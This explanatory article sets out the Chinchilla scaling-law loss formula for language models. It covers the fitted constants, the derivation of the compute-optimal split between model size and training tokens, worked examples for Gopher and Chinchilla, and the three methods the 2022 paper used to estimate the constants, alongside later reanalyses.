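# The Chinchilla loss formula: its fitted constants and the reanalyses that tested them

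## What the formula relates: model size, training data and compute

The Chinchilla loss formula is an equation that predicts how well a language model will do at the end of its training from two numbers: how large the model is and how much text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced it at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It reads

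L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), N the number of parameters in the model, D the number of tokens of training text, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that the team estimated from several hundred smaller training runs. The name comes from Chinchilla, the model that the team then built to test its conclusions. Developers have used the result to decide how to spend a training budget, and forecasters use it to estimate what future budgets will buy. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and arrived at different constants.

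### Tokens and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that the DeepMind team set out to revise, used a vocabulary of 50,257. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

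At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3, and certainty in the right token gives zero. The loss of the whole model is the average over many positions, measured in nats per token because the logarithm is natural. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over V tokens has a loss of ln V, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives. For 50,257 tokens, that is 10.8 nats.

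Nats are hard to picture, so researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to particle physics, describes it as the number of equally likely next tokens the model faces. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nat multiplies the perplexity by e^−0.1, or 0.905, a cut of about 10% whatever the starting loss. Small differences in loss therefore matter, unless they are within the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, which Kaplan and colleagues put at roughly 0.02.

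Losses from two projects are comparable only if both used the same kind of text and the same tokenizer. A vocabulary of longer tokens splits the same text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, which raises the loss per token without making the model any worse. The fitted values of E and A are therefore specific to the text and tokenizer used.

### Parameters and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training changes them little by little to reduce the loss. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps the hardware carries out, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

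Kaplan and colleagues worked out a short estimate of that cost. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. The total is 6N per token. Over D tokens,

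C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives an estimate of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for training. Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10^23.

The estimate leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, including one that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. Hoffmann and colleagues checked it against a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. *UberWeb* (2026) still uses it as the standard approximation, with one amendment for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, those that a given token uses. Such a model can have ten trillion parameters in total but take only as much compute to train as a model with slightly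 over one trillion.

### Power laws, with and without a floor

A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = K·x^−α for constants K and α. Multiplying x by c then multiplies y by c^−α, whatever the value of x. Taking logarithms gives log y = log K − α log x, so the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute. Their exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

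A pure power law approaches zero as scale increases, but the loss on real text cannot, because more than one word can reasonably come next at most points. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the language would have to spread its probability among those words, and this remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the text. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, but saw no sign that their models were nearing the limit and fitted their power laws without a constant for it. Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law for models of images, video and mathematics problems. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the part that shrinks with scale the reducible loss.

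The constant bends the line. Suppose that the floor is 2 nats, that the reducible loss starts at 1 nat, and that its exponent is 0.3, so that each tenfold increase in scale halves it:

| Scale | Loss | Loss minus the floor | Slope of the loss over the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 2.500 | 0.500 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 2.250 | 0.250 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.125 | 0.125 | −0.02 |

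On logarithmic axes, the third column is a straight line with a slope of −0.3, while the second flattens out. Someone who fitted a pure power law to only the first tenfold step of the second column would get an exponent of 0.08 instead of the true 0.3, and would predict a loss of about 2.1 nats at a scale of 100, where the curve gives 2.25. The floor and the exponent have to be estimated from the same data, so an error in one shifts the other. Zhao (2026) gives the same warning about fitted floors in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

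How precisely the loss floor can be estimated depends on the kind of data. For small images (8 by 8 pixels) and mathematics problems, Henighan and colleagues estimated it twice, once from the trend with model size and once from the trend with compute. The two estimates were 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for the images, but 0.28 and 0.14 for the mathematics problems. For ordinary language they could not get a meaningful estimate, even with results from GPT-3. Treating the floor as the true entropy of the data also requires assuming that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would model the text exactly, which nobody can test directly.

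These "laws" are regularities that researchers measured over families of similar runs, so the word is too strong. Zhao stresses that they are useful as long as architecture, data mixture, tokenizer and training recipe stay comparable.

### The allocation question

Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget C fixes the product of model size N and training tokens D, so a developer who doubles the model must halve the text. A very small model soon reaches the limit of what it can represent, and further text adds little. With a very large model, the budget runs out long before the parameters have settled into good values. The split with the lowest loss lies between these extremes, and researchers call it compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how large a model should be, and how many tokens it should train on, given a fixed number of FLOP.

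A laboratory wants to answer this question before training. It usually knows how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can typically afford to train its largest model only once. So it runs many small experiments, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates.

From about 2020 to 2022, most developers made their models larger but trained them on about the same amount of text, in line with Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most of any extra compute to increase model size. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the time. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, one by division and the other as 6ND.

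| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
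| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters. From these runs they concluded that the best model trained with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's own large model, would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, on more than four times as much text as Gopher.

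Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly equal compute budgets, though published estimates differ. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, using slightly different token counts from the rounded ones above. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 5.76 × 10^23 for Gopher, or 6.3 × 10^23 by a more detailed calculation.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and was worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was also lower, at 7.16 against 7.75, a gap of 0.08 nat. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution with this comparison because Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, which is more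 likely to include the test passages. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run.

This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute budget, but a much weaker test of the formula. Each model was trained only once. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its weights. In a side experiment at 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the extra precision lowered the loss on their own. Chinchilla's win at 70 billion parameters over Gopher's 280 billion also doesn't show whether 40 or 100 billion would have been better still. The team ran a cleaner comparison at a much smaller scale, training two models at 10^21 FLOP with the same batch size and learning rate. One had 2.80 billion parameters, about the size the team recommended, and the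 other had 4.74 billion, about the size implied by the earlier advice. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that a developer who followed the 2022 advice could reach the same loss with 1.75 times less compute at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about 4 times less at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. These estimates come from comparing two fitted formulas, without new training runs, so any error in the constants affects them directly.

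Twenty training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, which developers now often break on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a small one trained on far more data than the rule suggests. By the figures in *UberWeb*, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter, using about three times Chinchilla's compute.

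### What the constants give a forecaster

The simplest use is to choose a model size and amount of training data for a given compute budget. Bloomberg had 1.3 million GPU hours to train *BloombergGPT* (2023), a language model for finance. For that budget, two of the methods in the 2022 paper gave a model of 50 to 53 billion parameters trained on 1.1 to 1.2 trillion tokens. Bloomberg had only about 700 billion tokens, so it chose 50 billion parameters and reserved about 30% of the compute for failures and restarts.

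Forecasters apply the same calculation to future training runs. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If model size and data grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, each doubles every year. Their absolute sizes depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026. He takes 120 tokens per active parameter as optimal for a mixture-of-experts model, based on later experiments, and gets 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion tokens. With the old ratio of 20, the same compute would give 3.3 trillion parameters and 66 trillion tokens.

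The fitted constants also let the formula predict the loss, which the ratio of tokens to parameters alone cannot do. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* uses the formula to model a world in which the stock of text stops at 300 trillion tokens while compute keeps growing. In this scenario, larger models trained on the same text keep improving for the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, and then level off. As *Now this is forecasting* explains, Epoch's Direct Approach combines the formula with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms to estimate when AI will transform the economy, and correcting the inconsistencies that Epoch found in the formula makes the estimated date earlier.

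## The loss formula, its five constants and the allocation it implies

The three terms of the Chinchilla formula represent three limits on how well a language model can predict text: the next token is partly unpredictable, the model has a finite number of parameters, and it trains on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues took the terms from the risk decomposition, a standard way in statistical learning theory to split a predictor's expected error by cause. The decomposition is exact, but deriving power laws with fixed exponents from it requires several assumptions, some of which later work has tested.

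### The risk decomposition

Take a passage x and the token y that follows it. A predictor f assigns y a probability f(x)_y, and its expected loss L(f) is the average of −log f(x)_y over all text of the kind in the training data. The decomposition compares three predictors:

- f* is the best possible predictor of any kind.
- f_N is the best predictor that a transformer with N parameters can represent, however hard it would be to find. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind most large language models.)
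- f_ND is the model that training actually produces after one pass over D tokens.

The loss of the trained model is then

L(f_ND) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_ND) − L(f_N)].

This always holds, because the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same two quantities. Neither bracket can be negative, since f* is at least as good as f_N, and f_N is at least as good as f_ND.

L(f*) is the entropy of the text and becomes E in the formula. The gap between f* and f_N, the approximation error, becomes the parameter term A/N^α. This is the error a model of limited size would still have after perfect training. The gap between f_N and f_ND becomes the data term B/D^β, which covers both the error from training on only a sample of the language and the error from stopping after a limited number of steps. Theorists usually treat these errors separately. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for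 Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026), for example, lists them as statistical error and optimization error. With a single pass over the text, D controls both, so one term can cover them.

### What the decomposition leaves open

The decomposition doesn't imply that either gap follows a power law, or that the gap between f_N and f_ND is independent of model size, since both depend on N. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that this gap depends only on D. They reasoned that the convergence rate of stochastic gradient methods, which adjust the parameters after each small batch of examples, should depend on how smooth the loss is and not on the number of parameters.

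If the parameter and data terms simply add, as the formula assumes, an extra billion parameters lowers a model's loss by the same amount whether it trains on ten billion tokens or ten trillion. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Skaling* on a public grid of 404 training runs and found that parameters and data reinforce each other slightly. One of the rival formulas starts from this finding.

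Classical theory also suggests that the data term should depend on N, but in the opposite direction. A larger model can more easily fit chance patterns in its sample, which increases its variance error. At a fixed D, the loss should therefore eventually rise as N grows, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it always falls.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, offered an explanation based on a much simpler problem, in which a linear model with N parameters learns from D examples and uses each example once. They proved that the error above the noise floor behaves like the sum of a power law in N and a power law in D, the same form as the Chinchilla formula. The variance error is still present, but the other errors dominate it because a single pass doesn't let the model fit its sample closely. They conjecture that the same happens in language models, and cite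 as support earlier experiments in which models trained on the same text up to seven times and the simple formula no longer held.

The formula therefore applies to text that the model sees about once. Chinchilla's own training only approximately met this condition, since over 1.4 trillion tokens the model went through its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. In the linear setting, *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) shows that several passes can make the error fall faster with the number of examples than one pass. A developer who plans to repeat text can't count the repeats as fresh tokens or assume they are worthless.

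### Why theory suggested exponents of one half

Hoffmann and colleagues expected both exponents to be around 1/2. For the parameter term they relied on Siegel and Xu (2019), who proved in *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* that a network with n hidden neurons can approximate a large class of functions with an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). The theorem's setting is far from that of a language model. It covers networks with two layers, while Chinchilla has 80. It uses the number of neurons rather than parameters, though the two are proportional for a fixed input size. It also measures error as the distance between two functions, whereas a language model's loss is a cross-entropy. When two sets of probabilities are close, the excess cross-entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them, so the same theorem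 could as easily suggest an exponent near 1.

For the data term, Hoffmann et al. cited the known convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods, which go back to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro. The error of these methods shrinks no faster than D^(−1/2). The survey they cited covers convex problems, whose loss surface has a single valley, but a neural network's loss surface is not convex.

The fitted exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, both below 1/2. With an exponent of 1/2, halving a term takes four times as many parameters or tokens. With the fitted exponents, halving the parameter term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 11.4 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that future models and training methods should try to raise both exponents.

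The linear model gives a reason not to expect any universal value. In the main theorem of Lin and colleagues, the exponents depend on a property of the data, namely how quickly its variance falls off from the most important directions to the minor ones. If s > 1 measures the speed of that decline, the parameter exponent is s − 1 and the data exponent is (s − 1)/s. They simulated two cases and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results:

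| Decline of variance, s | Parameter exponent, theory | Parameter exponent, fitted | Data exponent, theory | Data exponent, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A parameter exponent of 0.34 would imply a data exponent of 0.25 in this setting, close to the 0.28 fitted in 2022. That similarity is weak evidence for the theory, because language models are not linear regressions and Epoch AI's refit puts the data exponent slightly above the parameter exponent, which this version of the theory rules out.

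### What the constants mean

The 2022 paper prints its exponents to two decimal places. *Chinchilla Scaling* found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file, and the calculations below use those values.

| Constant | Printed | Unrounded | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | The loss that no amount of parameters or data removes |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | The size of the parameter term, together with α |
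| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | How fast the parameter term shrinks as the model grows |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | The size of the data term, together with β |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | How fast the data term shrinks as the training text grows |

E is 1.6934 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4. Hoffmann and colleagues treat it as the entropy of natural text, which assumes that both power laws continue without limit, far beyond any run in the data. E also varies between datasets. Videau and colleagues fitted the same five-constant formula to two collections of training runs and got an E of 0.45 for one and 1.75 for the other.

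A and B are harder to interpret. A is the value of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, and B is the value of the data term after training on one token. Both are over 400 nats, while guessing evenly among Chinchilla's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats, so neither number describes a realistic model. They are extrapolations down to 1 from the smallest runs, which used around 70 million parameters and several billion tokens.

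Over such a distance, a small change in slope moves the end of the line a long way. If α rises by 0.01, the parameter term of a 70-billion-parameter model falls by 22% unless A rises by 28% to compensate. A fit to real runs determines the size of the term at the scales of those runs, so errors in α and A are correlated and largely cancel within that range. The near-equality of A and B isn't meaningful either, because A multiplies a power of a parameter count and B multiplies a power of a token count. Measuring data in words instead of tokens would change B.

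Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, avoid the problem by replacing each prefactor with the size of its term at a reference scale, for which they take the smallest value in the data. With round reference points of one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the 2022 formula becomes

L = 1.693 + 0.360 × (N/10^9)^−0.3392 + 0.302 × (D/10^11)^−0.2849.

This is the same function as before, but its coefficients are now easier to interpret. Limited size adds 0.36 nat to the loss of a model with one billion parameters, and limited data adds another 0.30 nat if it is trained on 100 billion tokens. This form also makes fits easier to compare. Epoch AI's refitted B is 2,085, five times the original, but its β is also larger, so its data term at 100 billion tokens is 0.20 nat, compared with 0.30 nat in the original fit.

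### The formula applied to Chinchilla

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, N^α is about 4,770 and D^β is about 2,890. So

L = 1.693 + 406.4/4,770 + 410.7/2,890 = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92 nats per token.

That is a perplexity of 6.8. The reducible loss is 0.227 nat, only 12% of the total. The rest is E.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 ≈ 1.97. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's greater size lowers the predicted loss by 0.03 nat, and its fewer training tokens raise it by 0.08. The formula therefore correctly predicts that Chinchilla has the lower loss, by about 0.05 nat. The size of this gap can't be checked against the 0.08 nat measured on Wikipedia articles, because the constants describe loss on the training mixture, which is different text.

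### Deriving the best split

Finding the compute-optimal split means minimizing L(N, D) while 6ND stays equal to the budget C. The constraint removes one of the two variables, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of model size alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^−α + B·(6/C)^β·N^β.

The parameter term falls as N grows. The data term now rises with N, because a larger model leaves less compute for text. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

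−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

Moving the negative part to the other side and multiplying by N^(α+1) gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β.

Taking the root of order α + β gives the best model size, and dividing C/6 by it gives the best number of tokens:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) and a = β/(α+β)

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β).

There is only one such point, and it is a minimum. Plotted against the logarithm of N, one term is a falling exponential and the other a rising one. Both curve upwards, so their sum does too.

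With the unrounded constants, αA = 137.9 and βB = 117.0, a ratio of 1.178, which gives G = 1.30. The allocation exponents are a = 0.456 and b = 0.544, so ten times the compute calls for a model 2.9 times as large and 3.5 times as many tokens. The data exponent is larger because the data term shrinks more slowly, so the number of tokens must grow faster than the model for the two terms to keep pace.

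E drops out because its derivative is zero, and A and B enter only through their ratio, so the allocation depends only on α, β and A/B. A fit could get E wrong, or overestimate A and B by the same factor, and still recommend the right model size, but forecasting the loss requires all five constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes choosing the ratio of N to D as the formula's intended use. In a small experiment, the formula described the DeepMind runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions for larger held-out runs got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones widened.

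### What holds at the optimum

Multiplying the zero-derivative condition by N turns it into a simple balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side of the equation is the reduction in loss from a proportional increase in parameters, and the right side is the reduction from the same proportional increase in data. As Videau and colleagues put it, a 1% larger model and 1% more text have the same effect on the loss at the optimum. If they didn't, moving compute from one to the other would lower the loss.

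At the optimum, the parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term. With the 2022 constants β/α is 0.84, so the data term should be about 1.2 times the parameter term, which gives a quick test of any training run. For Gopher, the data term is 4.1 times the parameter term, which suggests the model was much too large for the amount of training it received. For Chinchilla, the ratio is 1.7, so it was also too large by its developers' own formula, though by much less.

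Substituting the best N and D back into the formula shows what extra compute buys. The parameter term becomes proportional to C^(−aα) and the data term to C^(−bβ), and both exponents equal −αβ/(α+β). The reducible loss on the compute-optimal path is therefore itself a power law:

L_opt(C) − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the unrounded constants, the combined exponent is 0.155. Ten times the compute then removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 88 times the compute. If both exponents had been 1/2, as expected from theory, the combined exponent would have been 0.25, and 16 times the compute would have halved the reducible loss.

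Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the optimal number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (1/G²)·(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

This ratio is constant only if α = β. In the 2022 fit α is larger, so the ratio rises slowly with compute, from 34 at 10^21 FLOP, near the upper end of the fitted runs, to 113 at 10^27 FLOP. The paper's own projections from the parametric fit also rise, from 23 tokens per parameter for a model of 400 million parameters to 143 for one of ten trillion. The advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion is an approximation that treats the two exponents as equal. It does not specify the ratio's value, which comes from G. The refitted exponents are closer together and β is larger, so the ratio falls slightly with compute.

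### Gopher's budget

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22, and

N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565 ≈ 40 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (4.03 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens.

That is 59 tokens per parameter, about three times the ratio that Chinchilla used. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives about 70 for the same fit, a ratio that the unrounded constants reach at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The other two methods in the 2022 paper gave a best model of nearly 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, and a ratio near 20. That disagreement was one reason Epoch AI re-examined the constants.

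### How much a wrong split costs

The table holds the budget fixed and varies the model size. The last column shows deadweight compute loss, a measure from Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. It is the share of the budget that a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Compute wasted |
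|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 960 | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1.940 | 45% |
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 240 | 0.130 | 0.100 | 1.924 | 14% |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 | 0% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 | 9% |
| 140 billion | 690 billion | 5 | 0.067 | 0.174 | 1.935 | 37% |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.2 | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 | 66% |

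In terms of loss, the valley is very flat. Between 20 and 70 billion parameters, the tokens per parameter change by a factor of 12 and the loss by less than 0.006 nat. Near the minimum, whatever a larger model gains, its shorter training gives back almost exactly. For a model m times the optimal size, the extra loss is approximately

½ × αβ × (reducible loss at the optimum) × (ln m)².

Missing the optimal allocation by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.005 nat, because the product αβ is only about 0.097 and the reducible loss is small at this scale.

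The same miss looks worse when measured in compute, because reducible loss falls so slowly as the budget grows that a tiny loss penalty corresponds to a lot of FLOP. A similar approximation gives the wasted share of compute as about ½(α+β)(ln m)², or 0.31(ln m)² with the 2022 constants. This share doesn't depend on the budget, so missing the optimum by a factor of two wastes about 14% of the compute at any budget. Czech and colleagues calculated that, at the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP budget of Meta's Llama 3 405B, using 60% more tokens than the optimum would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The approximation with the 2022 constants gives 6.9%.

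Loss changes little near its minimum, so a developer has some freedom in choosing model size. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla for reasons of data and computational efficiency. The formula predicts a loss 0.003 nat higher than that of a 40-billion-parameter model. If 70 billion was the true optimum, as the other two methods suggested, the choice did not raise the loss.

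The flatness makes the optimum hard to find by experiment. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the loss varied from run to run by far more than the 0.003 nat that separates a 40-billion from a 70-billion-parameter model at Gopher's budget. The differences are larger in small experiments because their reducible loss is larger, but even at 10^21 FLOP a model twice the optimal size is only about 0.014 nat worse than the best one. A single pair of runs near the minimum can't show which size is better, so the estimate has to come from many runs over a wide range of sizes and depends on the curve researchers choose to fit through them.

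## How the 2022 paper estimated the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their training runs in three ways. The envelope method (Approach 1) and the parabola method (Approach 2) find the best model size at each compute budget without assuming a formula for the loss. Only the parametric fit (Approach 3) gives the five constants. All three used the same family of runs, so the first two methods serve as a check on the constants, and the paper's tables show that the parametric fit disagrees with them. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the envelope method gives an optimum of 1.5 trillion training tokens, the parabola method 1.7 trillion and the parametric fit 4.1 trillion.

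### The training runs

The team trained 400-odd models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in Kaplan and colleagues' study had fewer than 100 million. The training text was the mixture later used for Chinchilla: 45% web pages from DeepMind's own collection, 30% books, 10% C4 (a public collection of web text), 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia.

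Every run used less text than the dataset contained, so the models nearly always computed their loss on text they had not seen before. The team could therefore treat the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text, without a separate test set. Because training loss varies from batch to batch, they smoothed each curve over a window of ten steps.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The 2022 paper lowered it tenfold during a run along a cosine curve, which drops slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. To choose the curve's length, the researchers trained models with cosine cycles of 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the length of the run. When the cycle was more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse, because the run ended before the learning rate had come down far enough. The main experiments therefore matched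 the cycle to the length of each run.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought this choice explained part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who had trained every model on one schedule of 130 billion tokens and measured the loss at intermediate points. Partway through such a schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. This makes short runs look worse than they are, which shifts the apparent optimum at small compute budgets towards small models trained for longer. The bias fades at large budgets, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

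### The envelope method

For the envelope method, the team trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They then smoothed and interpolated each loss curve to get the run's loss at every amount of compute up to its end. The envelope is the lowest loss that any run reached for a given number of FLOP, which is the lower edge of the curves when they are drawn on one graph.

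They then picked 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and recorded the model size and token count of the run with the lowest loss at each. Power laws fitted to these points gave the allocation exponents, with model size and tokens both growing as C^0.50.

The method uses points from every part of each curve, but all the points on the envelope lay in the last 15% of their runs. A half-finished run still has a high learning rate, so a shorter run that has completed its schedule reaches a lower loss with the same compute. The method can choose only among the sizes that the team trained, so the best size rises in steps, which the power law smooths over.

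### The parabola method

For the parabola method, the team fixed nine compute budgets of 6×10^18, 10^19, 3×10^19, 6×10^19, 10^20, 3×10^20, 6×10^20, 10^21 and 3×10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, using fewer tokens for larger models so that the total compute stayed the same. Plotting final loss against model size at one budget gives an isoFLOP curve, and the team chose a wide enough range of sizes for each curve to show a clear minimum.

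They fitted a parabola to each curve, with the logarithm of model size on the horizontal axis:

L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r.

The parabola's minimum is at log N = −q/(2p). For example, if models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters reach final losses of 2.50, 2.46 and 2.48 nats with the same compute budget, the parabola through these points is lowest at about 2.2 billion parameters. The estimated optimum can therefore be a size that nobody trained. A power law fitted to the nine minima then gave allocation exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens.

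This method has fewer data points than the envelope method, but Hoffmann and colleagues considered them more representative of a fully trained model because each comes from the end of a run. They repeated the experiment on two other kinds of text, with four budgets each. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code, which suggests that roughly equal scaling wasn't specific to DeepMind's mixture.

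The method needs no nonlinear optimizer, which probably explains much of its popularity. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers that have used it. It fits 29 numbers (three coefficients for each of nine parabolas, plus a slope and an intercept for the power law), compared with five for the Chinchilla formula, and none of the 29 is E, A or B. Czech and colleagues also show that the parabola's minimum is slightly off the true minimum whenever α and β differ, even with noise-free data.

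### What the parametric fit minimizes

For the parametric fit, Hoffmann and colleagues pooled the final losses from both experiments. Each run i supplies three numbers: its model size N_i, its token count D_i and its measured loss L_i. The task is to choose E, A, B, α and β so that the formula's predictions come as close as possible to all the measured losses at once. They measured closeness by

the sum over runs of Huber_δ(log L̂(N_i, D_i) − log L_i),

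where L̂ is the loss that the formula predicts.

The quantity in brackets is the residual, the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the measured loss. The logarithms make the errors proportional, so a residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high, or 0.02 nat for a run that ended at 2 nats and 0.04 nat for one that ended at 4.

The Huber function, named after the statistician Peter Huber, sets the penalty for a residual z:

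- ½z² if |z| is at most δ
- δ(|z| − ½δ) if |z| is larger than δ

The fit penalizes small errors by their square, as in ordinary least squares, and large errors only in proportion to their size. The team set δ, the threshold between small and large errors, to 0.001.

| Residual | Approximate error in the loss | Squared-error penalty, ½z² | Huber penalty, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
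| 0.01 | 1% | 0.00005 | 0.0000095 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.125 | 0.0005 |

A run with a residual of 0.5 counts as much as 2,500 runs with a residual of 0.01 under squared error, but only as much as about 53 under the Huber penalty. This keeps a few failed or unusual runs from dominating the fit, as they would under squared error.

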